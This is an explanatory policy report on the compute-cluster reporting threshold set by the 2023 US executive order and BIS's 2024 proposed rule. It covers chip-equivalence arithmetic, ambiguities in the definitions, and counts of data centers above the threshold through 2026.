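# Reporting thresholds for large AI computing clusters, and what the reports could show about national computing capacity

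## What the 2023 order required and what became of it

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of it instructed federal agencies on how to use and oversee AI, but Section 4.2(a)(ii) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". In practice, this means a very large group of networked machines for training AI. Owners had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

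A government that received all such reports could in principle add them up to learn how much AI computing capacity the country had. The United States never published such a total. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before a permanent reporting system had started, and any reports that owners had already submitted have not become public.

Biden's order left the definition of a large cluster to the Secretary of Commerce, who had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then keep the definition up to date. Until the Secretary set a definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. The Bureau of Industry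 and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs US export controls, was responsible for collecting the reports.

### How many chips make 10^20 operations per second

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images; others are custom designs for particular algorithms. In the field, "compute" means both this hardware and the amount of calculation it performs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of calculation to the distance a car has travelled. The cluster threshold is measured in operations per second (OP/s), which corresponds to the car's speed.

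An operation is one basic arithmetic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The order counted both integer operations, which use whole numbers, and floating-point operations, which use numbers stored as digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. Most of the work in training a model consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. BIS later proposed counting each such multiply-and-add as two operations, in line with industry practice.

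A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Numbers with more bits hold more digits but take more circuitry to process and more time to move, so the same chip can generally do more 8-bit operations per second than 16-bit ones. The order did not specify a precision. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, pointed this out in the week of the signing and guessed that the White House meant 16 bits, since AI companies usually report performance that way.

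Manufacturers' data sheets often give a doubled speed for calculations in which many of the values are zero (called sparsity), because the chip can skip the zeros. Dense performance is the peak speed without the doubling, and it is the fairer basis for comparing chips.

To compare clusters that contain different chips, analysts convert them into a common unit. The usual one is the Nvidia H100, a data center GPU that many AI companies were buying when Biden signed the order. Its dense peak at 8 bits is 1.979 x 10^15 OP/s, or nearly two thousand trillion operations every second. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is that much capacity, so a newer chip with twice the 8-bit peak counts as two. Dividing the threshold by the speed of one chip gives

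10^20 ÷ (1.979 x 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100e.

The H100 runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so reaching 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits takes about 101,000 of them. A company with 70,000 H100s in one cluster would therefore have been above the threshold under one reading of the order and below it under the other.

A cluster is a set of machines joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. The network matters as much as the chips because training a large model splits the arithmetic across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves chips idle. A data center may hold one or more clusters, and the order required a separate capacity figure for each cluster.

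### Why a government would want the figure

BIS gave its own reasons in September 2024, when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries on which the military depends. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI and would come to need the most capable general-purpose models. It said officials therefore had to know how many US companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so, so that they could decide whether the government should stimulate development. This is fairly traditional industrial planning, and it depends more on a list of capable companies than on a total of their computing capacity.

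Export policy comes closer to needing a total of computing capacity. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that many countries could buy. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a country could get a higher cap through an agreement with Washington, and companies could get one by meeting security standards and accepting strict reporting rules. The Trump administration abandoned that rule but later returned to the idea of regulating by quantity. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft from early 2026 that linked export licensing to planned computing capacity, with shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at the low end. The government withdrew the draft in March 2026, and a US official told Reuters that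 it had never passed an early stage.

Officials who set national caps need to know roughly how much computing capacity each country already has. Cluster reports to the US government would have covered machines in the United States and, under the rule BIS proposed, machines that US companies held through foreign branches. They would not have covered clusters that foreign companies ran in their own countries. The reports could still have given officials a US figure to compare with those of other countries.

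The explanation closest to the text of the order is that the government wanted to know who could train the largest models. The order also required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster exactly at the 10^20 OP/s threshold would take about eleven and a half days to perform that many operations at its theoretical peak. Real training runs sustain only part of the peak, so a few weeks to a couple of months is more realistic. Section 4.2(c), which dealt with foreign customers who rent American computing power, combined the two figures explicitly. Its interim test for a worrying model was that it needed more than 10^26 operations and that the customer trained it on a cluster of 10^20 OP/s. The cluster threshold thus identified places where someone could train such a model in a reasonable time. That purpose doesn't require reports on smaller clusters,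 however much capacity they have in total.

### The survey of January 2024

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to put the reporting duty into effect. BIS issued a mandatory survey on 26 January. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that agencies had completed every 90-day task. It said that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share vital information with the Commerce Department, and that they "must likewise report large computing clusters able to train these systems".

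The group described in that announcement was narrower than the "anyone" covered by the order. BIS later explained in the Federal Register that it had sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The order used that term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security, for example by helping non-experts to make biological weapons. A company that both trained such models and owned data centers would have received the survey, but a company that only rented out chips, or a university or investor that owned a cluster without training such models on it, would not have unless BIS had another reason to include it.

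The survey had this gap from the start, and it is a serious one for anyone who wants a national total. Even complete and accurate answers from every recipient would have covered only the capacity of the leading model developers. How far that falls short of all the capacity above the reporting threshold depends on how much belonged in early 2024 to companies that only rent out computing capacity. Nobody outside the government can work that out from the survey, because BIS did not publish the recipients' names. BIS does not seem to have regarded the survey as a finished system. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), its press release about the permanent rule, called the survey a pilot.

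### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS proposed the permanent rule on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to any person in the United States. This time it explicitly covered cloud providers. BIS kept the 10^20 figure, specified that it meant performance without sparsity, and changed some of the other conditions, including the network speed.

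Reporting would have worked in two stages. First, anyone who was acquiring or developing a cluster above the threshold, or who planned to do so within six months of the notice's due date, would email a notice to BIS. Notices would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and the government could learn of a new cluster up to six months before its owner had it. BIS would then send questions, and the owner would have 30 calendar days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to answer follow-up questions. An owner with nothing new to report would send a short statement saying so every quarter, and could stop after seven such statements in a row.

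Companies that had completed the January survey would have had to report only additions, updates and changes. In effect, BIS planned to use the survey as a baseline and update it quarterly, which is a sensible way to maintain a running total as long as the baseline is complete.

The proposal had a weakness that is easy to miss. BIS listed four topics that its follow-up questions would have to address:

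- activities related to training models, and the security around them
- ownership of the finished models' weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned)
- results of safety tests
- any other information about safety, reliability or national security risks.

All of these primarily concern models. The list omits a cluster's location and total computing power, which the order had required companies to report. BIS could still have asked for them, since the list was a minimum, and it repeated the order's requirement in its introduction to the rule. But the binding text would have guaranteed only notice of a forthcoming cluster above the threshold, and such notices would show the number of clusters but not their sizes.

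BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. The range is odd because BIS had sent out a mandatory survey on the same subject more than seven months earlier. It may be a cautious figure for the legal analysis of effects on small businesses, where it appears. Outsiders can learn very little from the estimate, because the range starts at zero and covers only the number of companies, not the number of clusters or their capacity.

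SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, urged BIS to cut the survey down to the data points that national security required, partly so that the bureau could process what it received. It also warned that companies had different methods for counting the operations they used in training, and asked for a consistent baseline. That baseline would serve the government's interest as much as the companies', because the sum of reports from owners who count differently has no clear meaning.

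### Revocation, and what remains of the reports

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 earlier orders and memoranda, including Biden's AI order (section 2(ggg)). Trump gave no reason specific to computing clusters. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025), the revocation immediately halted implementation of the requirements on AI developers. Three days later, Trump signed a further order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which required officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy of American AI dominance. Neither order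 mentions the BIS proposal by name.

The proposal seems to have ended there, as BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, but the entry is based on a copy from November 2024 and does not cover what happened after the revocation. It is unconfirmed whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal or let it lapse. Either way, no owner ever had to send a quarterly notice, so the difference matters little for measurement.

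The survey did take place, and a 2025 paperwork filing by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, probably refers to it. The filing lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment", without a date, among the surveys BIS had conducted since its previous filing. BIS wrote that it typically delivers a final report within 12 to 18 months of a request, that it aggregates all data before publication, and that respondents can ask for the public version. If that period began with the January 2024 survey, the earliest normal date for a report was six days after Trump revoked the order.

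A second survey shows that publication was possible. In the same month, January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security used the same law to ask companies how they obtained legacy chips, older types used in cars and medical devices. The resulting report included public findings on how widely critical US industries used Chinese-made chips. No comparable report on the AI survey appears to have come out. Besides the change of government, the small number of respondents may have played a part, because a total for a handful of well-known companies reveals more about each one than a total for a whole industry does.

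There is no public series of cluster reports, and BIS has not published a total from the one survey it carried out. Anyone who wants to know how much of the country's computing capacity the reports would have captured has to reconstruct them from public information about the clusters, starting with which clusters an owner would have had to report.

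## Testing whether a cluster must be reported

To find out whether a cluster had to be reported, its owner would have had to check its peak capacity, its network speed and how far apart its machines were, and then whether the reporting duty applied to the owner. Biden's order and BIS's proposed rule set these conditions differently. The table compares them, using the White House text of the order and the Federal Register text of the rule.

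| Condition | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak capacity | 10^20 OP/s "for training AI" | more than 10^20 OP/s "for AI training", without sparsity; a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations |
| Precision | not specified | not specified |
| Network | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
| Physical extent | a single datacenter | no condition |
| Who reports | companies, individuals and other organizations that acquire, develop or possess a cluster | US persons, including foreign branches, that acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster |

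BIS never finalized the rule, so nobody had to decide the borderline cases. Several real sites are close enough to the threshold that their owners could have argued either that they had to report or that they did not.

### Peak capacity and precision

Both versions use the theoretical maximum. An owner multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet and deducts nothing for chips that sit idle, break down or wait for data. This method is crude, but it suits a reporting duty because an auditor can check the result with only an invoice and a data sheet. However, a data sheet lists several peak speeds, so the result depends on which one the owner uses.

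Nvidia rates the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Both figures assume sparsity and halve without it, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a German university computing service's reference page. Under the order, an owner could therefore also have used the 8-bit figure with sparsity, which puts the reporting threshold at about 25,300 H100s, half the number without sparsity.

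BIS ruled out that reading when it excluded sparsity. It also specified that a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, which prevented owners from counting it as one and halving the calculated capacity of every chip. It did not specify which numerical precision to use.

The only guidance is the phrase "for AI training". Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the capacity of AI data centers, uses 8-bit dense performance because, to the best of its knowledge, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers without sparsity. Its *Methodology* adds that it expects shorter formats, such as 4-bit integers, to be more common in inference (running a finished model). If that is right, 8 bits is the sensible reading of both texts today, although Data Center Dynamics's guess of 16 bits was reasonable in 2023.

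Under a reading that follows training practice, a cluster can cross the reporting threshold without its owner adding a chip, because its counted capacity rises when developers move to shorter numbers. That shift has already begun. Nvidia's current chip, Rubin, has an official 4-bit figure for training, and Google rates its newest training chip, the TPU 8t, at 4 bits. (TPUs, or tensor processing units, are Google's AI chips.) According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, a "superpod" of 9,600 TPU 8t chips reaches 121 exaFLOP/s at that precision. One exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second, so the threshold is 100 exaFLOP/s, and one superpod exceeds it. If the chip runs half as fast at 8 bits, the same superpod reaches about 60 exaFLOP/s, well below the threshold.

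Published figures sometimes mix precisions. Heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives 11.6 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits for a pod of 1,152 TPU 8i chips, Google's companion design for inference. That is 10.1 petaFLOP/s per chip (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second). The article also describes the TPU 8t, with 12.6 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, as about 25% faster than the 8i. The 25% figure results only from dividing a 4-bit figure by an 8-bit one, unless one of the labels is wrong. An official adding up reported totals that don't state a precision could make the same mistake and be off by a factor of two.

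Even the number of bits doesn't fully determine which performance figure to use, because both texts mention integer and floating-point operations together. For a rack of 72 B300 chips, Nvidia lists 720 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit floating point and only 24 in 8-bit integers. "Theoretical maximum" presumably means the higher of the two, but BIS should have said so.

### The line in chips and megawatts

Nvidia followed the H100 with the B200 and its B300 variant, and Rubin is now in full production. The table shows how many of each chip it takes to reach the 10^20 threshold, using dense performance throughout.

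| Chip | Dense peak at 8 bits (petaFLOP/s) | Chips at the line, 16 bits | Chips at the line, 8 bits | Chips at the line, 4 bits | IT power at the line, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.98 | 101,000 | 50,500 | no 4-bit rating | about 74 MW |
| B200 | 5.0 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | about 42 MW |
| B300 | 5.0 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 | about 45 MW |
| Rubin | 17.5 | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 | 14 to 18 MW |

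The threshold in the B200 row depends on how the chips are packaged. Nvidia rates the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, at 720 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits with sparsity. That is 10 petaFLOP/s per chip, or 5 dense, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* lists the same dense figure. Nvidia also sells the B200 on boards of eight. *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments*, a comparison by the hardware vendor Exxact, lists such a board at 72 petaFLOP/s with sparsity, or 4.5 dense per chip. At that speed, the threshold is about 22,200 chips instead of 20,000. If an owner reported only "B200s", the government's estimate of the cluster's computing capacity would be uncertain by about a tenth.

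The B300 matches the B200 at 8 and 16 bits but is faster at 4 bits, where Nvidia lists 1,080 petaFLOP/s per rack without sparsity, or 15 per chip. According to Nvidia, one Rubin chip does 4 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 35 in 4-bit training. The order does not specify a precision, so the figure for a 2023 chip could differ by a factor of two depending on whether it was measured at 8 or 16 bits. For Rubin the difference is more than a factor of four, and nearly nine if 4-bit training counts.

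Amazon and Google build their own chips, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold differs again. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) rates Amazon's Trainium3 at 2.52 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, so about 39,700 of them would reach the threshold. Amazon groups 144 chips into an UltraServer, and 277 UltraServers would exceed the threshold. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives 42.5 exaFLOP/s for a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips, the generation before the TPU 8t. If that is an 8-bit figure, about 21,700 chips would reach the threshold, so three pods would exceed it but two would not.

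Most of the power figures in the table come from sites with estimates of both chip count and IT power. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data with chip counts, lists 12,963 H100s running on 19 MW at a Microsoft site in San Antonio. That is nearly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, about twice the 700 watts the chip itself can draw, because the servers and network also need power. At that rate, 50,500 H100s need about 74 MW. The same calculation gives a little over 2 kilowatts per chip for the B200 and B300.

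The lower figure for Rubin comes from Nvidia, which fits 40,000 chips into a 100 MW site. At that density a cluster would reach the reporting threshold at about 14 MW, although this is the manufacturer's best case. The higher figure comes from a site under construction near Narvik in northern Norway. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects 265,000 H100e there on 92 MW, which would put the threshold at between 17 and 18 MW. Only Rubin-class chips come close to that much computing power per megawatt.

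Clusters of older or weaker chips need more power to reach the reporting threshold. Google's campus at Papillion, Nebraska, runs three earlier TPU generations. Globaia's copy of the data lists it at 237 MW and about 100,600 H100e, so a cluster with the same mix of chips would reach the threshold at about 119 MW. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in China uses the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy US export controls. The site has about 213,000 chips and uses 169 MW, but its capacity is only 32,000 H100e. It uses four times as much power as a B200 cluster exactly at the threshold and has less than two-thirds of the capacity.

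An outsider can therefore learn very little from a megawatt figure alone about whether a site reaches the reporting threshold. A building with 42 MW of IT power is at the threshold if it holds B200s, a little over halfway there if it holds H100s, and two to three times above it if it holds Rubins.

### Two sites near the line

In 2025 CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips, installed a cluster in southern Norway, in a building it leases from a local firm, Bulk Infrastructure. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* estimates the cluster's capacity at 1.00 x 10^20 OP/s, based on 20,096 B200 chips at 5 petaFLOP/s each, or 100.5 exaFLOP/s in total. That is about half a percent, or 96 chips, above the reporting threshold of 10^20 OP/s, so removing two racks would bring the cluster below it.

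At 4.5 petaFLOP/s per chip, the same cluster would reach only 90 exaFLOP/s. Dataconomy's *CoreWeave and Bulk Infrastructure partner for major NVIDIA AI deployment in Norway* (2025) reported that CoreWeave would use GB200 NVL72 racks, which supports the higher rating. But Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from the building's 42 MW, and that method can't distinguish 20,096 chips from 19,000 or 21,000. CoreWeave knows the true number, so it could easily have applied the 8-bit test. An outsider can say only that the site is near the threshold at 8 bits, far below it at 16 bits and about double it at 4 bits.

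By contrast, the number of chips is public for the Melbourne cluster that Firmus, an AI infrastructure company, is running for a customer. DataCenterNews' *Firmus inks multi-year Nvidia AI factory deal in Melbourne* (2026) reported a contract for about 18,400 B300s, and Epoch AI's *Southgate Melbourne* estimates that the site opened in August 2026 with 41 MW of power. All the uncertainty comes from which numerical precision the definition of computing capacity uses, because the cluster has 46 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, 92 at 8 bits and 276 at 4 bits.

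At 8-bit precision, Firmus is 1,600 chips, or 23 racks, short of the threshold. Epoch AI's satellite images show more cooling equipment on the roof than the announced chips need, so the company may well have room for the additional 1,600. If Firmus had been subject to the proposed rule's reporting duty, a plan to add that many chips within the next six months would itself have triggered a notice.

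### Network speed

In both versions the machines must be "transitively connected" by data center networking above a minimum speed. This means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even though no cable runs between them. The definition fits large clusters, where traffic between distant machines passes through several switches. An owner could in principle stay below the reporting threshold by breaking the chain with a slow link, but the two halves could then no longer train one model efficiently, which is the ability the government cared about.

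Any large cluster that follows Nvidia's designs since the H100 passes both tests, including BIS's higher minimum of 300 Gbit/s. Nvidia's H100 page compares H100 clusters on NDR InfiniBand, a type of network that runs at 400 Gbit/s per port, with clusters of the earlier A100 chip on the older HDR type, which runs at 200. The B200 racks have a 400 Gbit/s network card for every chip, according to SemiAnalysis, and the B300 racks have 800 Gbit/s per chip.

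A cluster of A100s on HDR would have met the order's networking minimum but not the higher one. An A100 is worth about a third of an H100 by Epoch AI's conversions, so such a cluster would have needed over 150,000 chips to reach 10^20 at 8 bits. The higher minimum therefore mostly excluded clusters that the capacity test already excluded.

Amazon may be the exception. AWS gives each Trainium3 UltraServer up to 28.8 Tbit/s of bandwidth to the machines outside it. If that figure is for the 144-chip version, each chip gets 200 Gbit/s, which is above the order's minimum but below the rule's. However, AWS also describes an UltraServer as 36 servers of four chips, and each of those servers would get 800 Gbit/s.

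The definition refers to machines, so the figure per server is the more natural one, and the cluster passes. It would still have been useful for the rule to specify which figure to use, because Amazon says it can join hundreds of thousands of these chips in one cluster, and 100,000 would be two and a half times the threshold.

### One datacenter or several

A client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), described the rule's threshold for clusters as higher than the order's, citing the network speed. The rule does require a faster network, but BIS also dropped the requirement that all the machines sit in a single datacenter, which loosened the definition much more than the faster network tightened it.

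Microsoft's computing capacity in San Antonio exceeds the reporting threshold only if its two buildings are counted together. Epoch AI's *Microsoft SAT40* describes an older building with about 32,400 H100s, which opened in 2024, and a newer one with 12,750 B300s, which opened in December 2025. Each has roughly 64 exaFLOP/s at 8-bit precision, which is below the threshold, but their combined total of about 128 exaFLOP/s is above it.

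Under the order, the answer depends on whether a fast network joins the two buildings and whether two buildings on one property are a "single datacenter", which the order doesn't define. Under the rule, it depends only on the network. The different chip generations don't matter in either version, since both require only a set of connected machines. Engineers would rarely want to spread one training run over H100s and B300s, because the slower chips hold back the faster ones, but that doesn't affect the test, which depends on whether the machines are connected.

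Epoch AI's *Microsoft SAT14* covers a second pair of buildings across the city, with a similar mix of H100s and B300s. Even with both buildings counted, this site reaches only 89 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits, so on its own it is below the threshold and would not have had to be reported under the order.

SAT14 and SAT40 are about 14 kilometers apart, according to the coordinates in Globaia's copy of the data. If Microsoft runs a fast enough private link between them, the rule could treat all four buildings as one cluster of 217 exaFLOP/s, and Microsoft would have to include SAT14 in its report. There is no public evidence of such a link. Epoch AI's estimates cover sites but not networks, so they cannot show where one cluster ends and another begins.

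Developers have begun to train single models across buildings and campuses. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, calls this a growing focus and cites Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. Google's new network for the TPU 8t connects up to 134,000 chips with a combined 1,690 exaFLOP/s at 4-bit precision, according to supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood's notes from a 2026 conference. BIS was right to drop the old condition if it wanted to keep up with these changes.

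BIS's replacement is vague, though. The binding text requires "data center networking", which could exclude long-distance fiber between cities. In its summary of the test earlier in the document, BIS wrote only "networking", which would include it. Large cloud companies connect their data centers with private fiber that carries far more than 300 Gbit/s in total. On the widest reading, a company's entire AI fleet is one cluster, so the company would send BIS a single notice and count every small site on the network towards the total. On the narrowest reading, each campus is separate and the small ones would not be reported.

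### Who has to report

The order did not mention nationality, but BIS limited the reporting duty to a "covered U.S. person". The test concerns the cluster's owner, regardless of where the cluster is.

CoreWeave is a US company, so it would have had to report its Norwegian chips if it holds them directly or through a branch, which is part of the same legal entity. A subsidiary is a separate company, and one formed under Norwegian law is not an organization formed under US law. Under the literal text, CoreWeave could have avoided reporting the cluster by placing it in such a subsidiary. BIS could have replied that the US parent had still "acquired" or "developed" the cluster, and that argument has some force if the parent ordered and paid for the chips.

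The same question would arise for Oracle's probable site on Batam in Indonesia. The site has been well above the reporting threshold since a third building opened in April 2026, and has about 84,000 H100e according to Globaia's copy of the data. This is a large gap because US companies commonly run overseas operations through local subsidiaries. Adding a short phrase such as "and the entities they control" would have closed it.

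The opposite case is a foreign company with machines in the United States. Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, leases two buildings at Lake Mariner in New York State. Epoch AI estimates that they hold 28,463 B200s, or 142 exaFLOP/s. If Core42 runs the site through a company formed in a US state, that company is covered. If the foreign company holds the chips itself, the rule does not appear to cover it, because the definition's clause on persons located in the United States applies only to individuals. The order's broader wording would have included it.

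Three parties can have some claim to a single cluster: the company that owns the building, the company that owns the chips and the customer that uses them. The duty to report under both the order and the rule depends on who acquires, develops or possesses the cluster. BIS defined a dozen terms at the end of its proposal, but possession was not one of them.

The landlord is the easiest to rule out. Bulk provides a building, power and cooling in Norway, but it didn't buy the chips and can't train a model on them. It houses machines that belong to someone else, and a landlord would have to report only if it also owned them.

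It is harder to decide whether a cloud customer possesses a cluster. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, Oracle or SoftBank owns the hardware at Stargate, a group of very large US data centers, and OpenAI uses it. Oracle and SoftBank possess the hardware in the ordinary sense of the word, but a customer with sole use of a whole cluster for several years controls it in most of the ways that matter for training a model. OpenAI would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not have to report the cluster. If BIS had decided that both the owner and the customer possessed a cluster, it would have received two reports of it, and anyone adding up the reports would have had to remove the duplicates.

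Whether the US government gets any report on a cluster abroad can depend on how possession is defined. Epoch AI believes that the chips at Narvik probably belong to Nscale, a British cloud company, and that Microsoft will probably use them. Their projected capacity is more than five times the reporting threshold. If only the owner has to report, the cluster will be missing from the US figures, even though a US company may use its entire output. If the exclusive user has to report, Microsoft must include it.

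The Melbourne site raises the same issue. Firmus would probably not be a covered person, but its customer, which DataCenterNews describes only as a leading global technology company, might be. If so, the customer would have had to decide whether its contract amounted to possession and which precision to use.

BIS also changed what triggers a report. The order required a report from anyone who "possess[es]" a large cluster, while the rule applies to "coming into possession" of one. Read strictly, the rule didn't require a report from a company that had owned its cluster since before the rule and hadn't received the January 2024 survey. BIS probably did mean to include such companies, because it wrote in its introduction to the rule that companies which "have developed" large clusters would have to submit information. But the introduction isn't binding, and a government needs to know about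 old clusters as well as new ones to measure total capacity.

According to Mayer Brown, a company that failed to report risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial next to the $1.6 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the Norwegian cluster, but the threat of prison is not, and a first notice required only an email. A US company near the threshold would probably have sent one to be safe. The important doubtful cases were foreign subsidiaries and the customers of foreign owners, whose lawyers could have advised in good faith that they had nothing to report.

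## Counting the facilities above the line, and how fast the number grew

In September 2024, BIS estimated that its definitions would cover between zero and 15 companies, the only figure the government published for how many owners they would reach. In the Federal Register, BIS didn't name the companies or explain how it reached that range. It wrote that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", which implies that any companies in the range mostly qualified through their clusters. BIS expected the number to rise over the next few years and noted that the Secretary of Commerce might limit the increase by updating the technical conditions.

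Public records of AI data centers are now detailed enough to check that range and extend the count to late 2026. The result depends heavily on whether you count companies, facilities or clusters.

### Companies, facilities and clusters

BIS counted companies because companies would file the reports, although each report would have been about a cluster. Outsiders can rarely tell from a satellite image who owns the chips in a building or which machines share a fast network, so they count facilities instead.

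Epoch AI treats buildings as one AI data center if they are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings don't have to share a network, so a facility above the line may contain several clusters that are each below it, or be one part of a cluster that spans several sites.

It is not always clear what counts as one facility. Epoch AI records two data centers at one address in Barker, New York. Core42 leases one of them, a pair of buildings at Lake Mariner with about 71,800 H100e. A company called AI XPV Platform owns the other, a newer building with about 58,600 H100e that the AI developer Anthropic probably uses. These are two facilities above the line if counted by owner, but one facility with about 130,000 H100e if counted by address. The combined facility is above the line even at 16-bit precision, although neither data center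 would be on its own.

The opposite problem arises in Sandston, Virginia, where the data center company QTS has three neighboring campuses. Epoch AI lists them separately, and Globaia's September 2026 copy gives their capacities as about 243,000, 183,000 and 175,000 H100e. The tenants are undisclosed. If one company rents all three, a government would receive reports from one owner, possibly about a single very large cluster. If the tenants are different, it would receive three unrelated reports. An outside count would include three facilities in either case.

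### The count at four dates

Epoch AI attaches dated notes to each site. A typical note identifies the buildings that looked finished in a satellite image and gives its analysts' estimate of the site's capacity on that day. Some of the dates are also estimates, such as a date set three months after the last construction equipment left.

Globaia's copy also includes a monthly series, which fills the gaps between dated notes by linear interpolation. This makes it unreliable for counting sites. The series lists Google's campus at Red Oak, Texas, at 62,500 H100e on 1 September 2024, almost a year before its first building opened. On that day it has 13 sites above the line, compared with two in the dated notes.

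The table uses the latest dated note on or before each day. This can undercount computing power, because an owner may install chips months before the next note, but it avoids counting chips that aren't yet installed at construction sites. The 16-bit columns set the threshold at about 101,000 H100e for every site, as if all chips ran half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, which is true of Nvidia's H100, B200 and B300.

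| Date | US, 8 bits | World, 8 bits | US, 16 bits | World, 16 bits | Largest site counted (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023: Biden signs the order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40,600 |
| 11 September 2024: BIS proposes its rule | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100,600 |
| 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the order | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 123,800 |
| 30 November 2026 | 52 | 58 | 39 | 43 | 1,475,000 |

All of these are minimums. They cover 67 sites that Epoch AI expected to grow to no more than about 672,000 H100e. The last row combines those sites, as of 4 September, with the five largest on Epoch AI's list of 30 November: Colossus 2 in Memphis, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta.

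When Biden signed the order in October 2023, the largest site on record was a Microsoft campus in Iowa known as Project Osmium, with 25,000 A100s and about 32,700 H100s. The order's reporting threshold was about 25% above that site's computing capacity at 8-bit precision. Officials therefore appear to have set the threshold just above the largest existing facility, though it is unclear whether they knew that.

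The zero for 2023 is the least reliable number in the table. It means only that nobody has documented a facility above the line in October 2023, and there may have been one. Only five of the 67 sites had any recorded AI capacity by then, about 157,000 H100e in total. Epoch AI set out to track the world's largest data centers today, so a site that was large in 2023 but is no longer among them could easily be missing. Even the Osmium entry is partly inferred, because Epoch AI dated the second building using an estimate of how many H100s Microsoft had in 2023.

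Three sites were above the line when BIS published its range with the proposal on 11 September 2024. QTS's first Richmond campus had passed the line in June, Google's campus at Papillion in August, and Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), on 2 September. Google's campus at New Albany, Ohio, passed it on 13 September.

At 16 bits none of them qualified, but two were close. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s, which come to just under 99 exaFLOP/s, so it was about 1,060 chips short. Papillion was within half a percent of the line. The bottom of BIS's range therefore matches a strict reading of its definition, although the match may be a coincidence.

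Other readings of the rule would have required more companies to report. The rule had no single-datacenter condition, so Microsoft could have been above the line if it had joined its four recorded sites by a fast network. Together they had about 115,000 H100e, though none had more than 41,000. The rule also covered plans for the following six months. In that time Meta, Amazon and Microsoft each took at least one site over the line, so at least five companies, including Google and xAI, would have had to notify BIS. Undisclosed tenants at three more sites could raise that to eight. That total is near the middle of BIS's range and is probably the best available guess at the true number.

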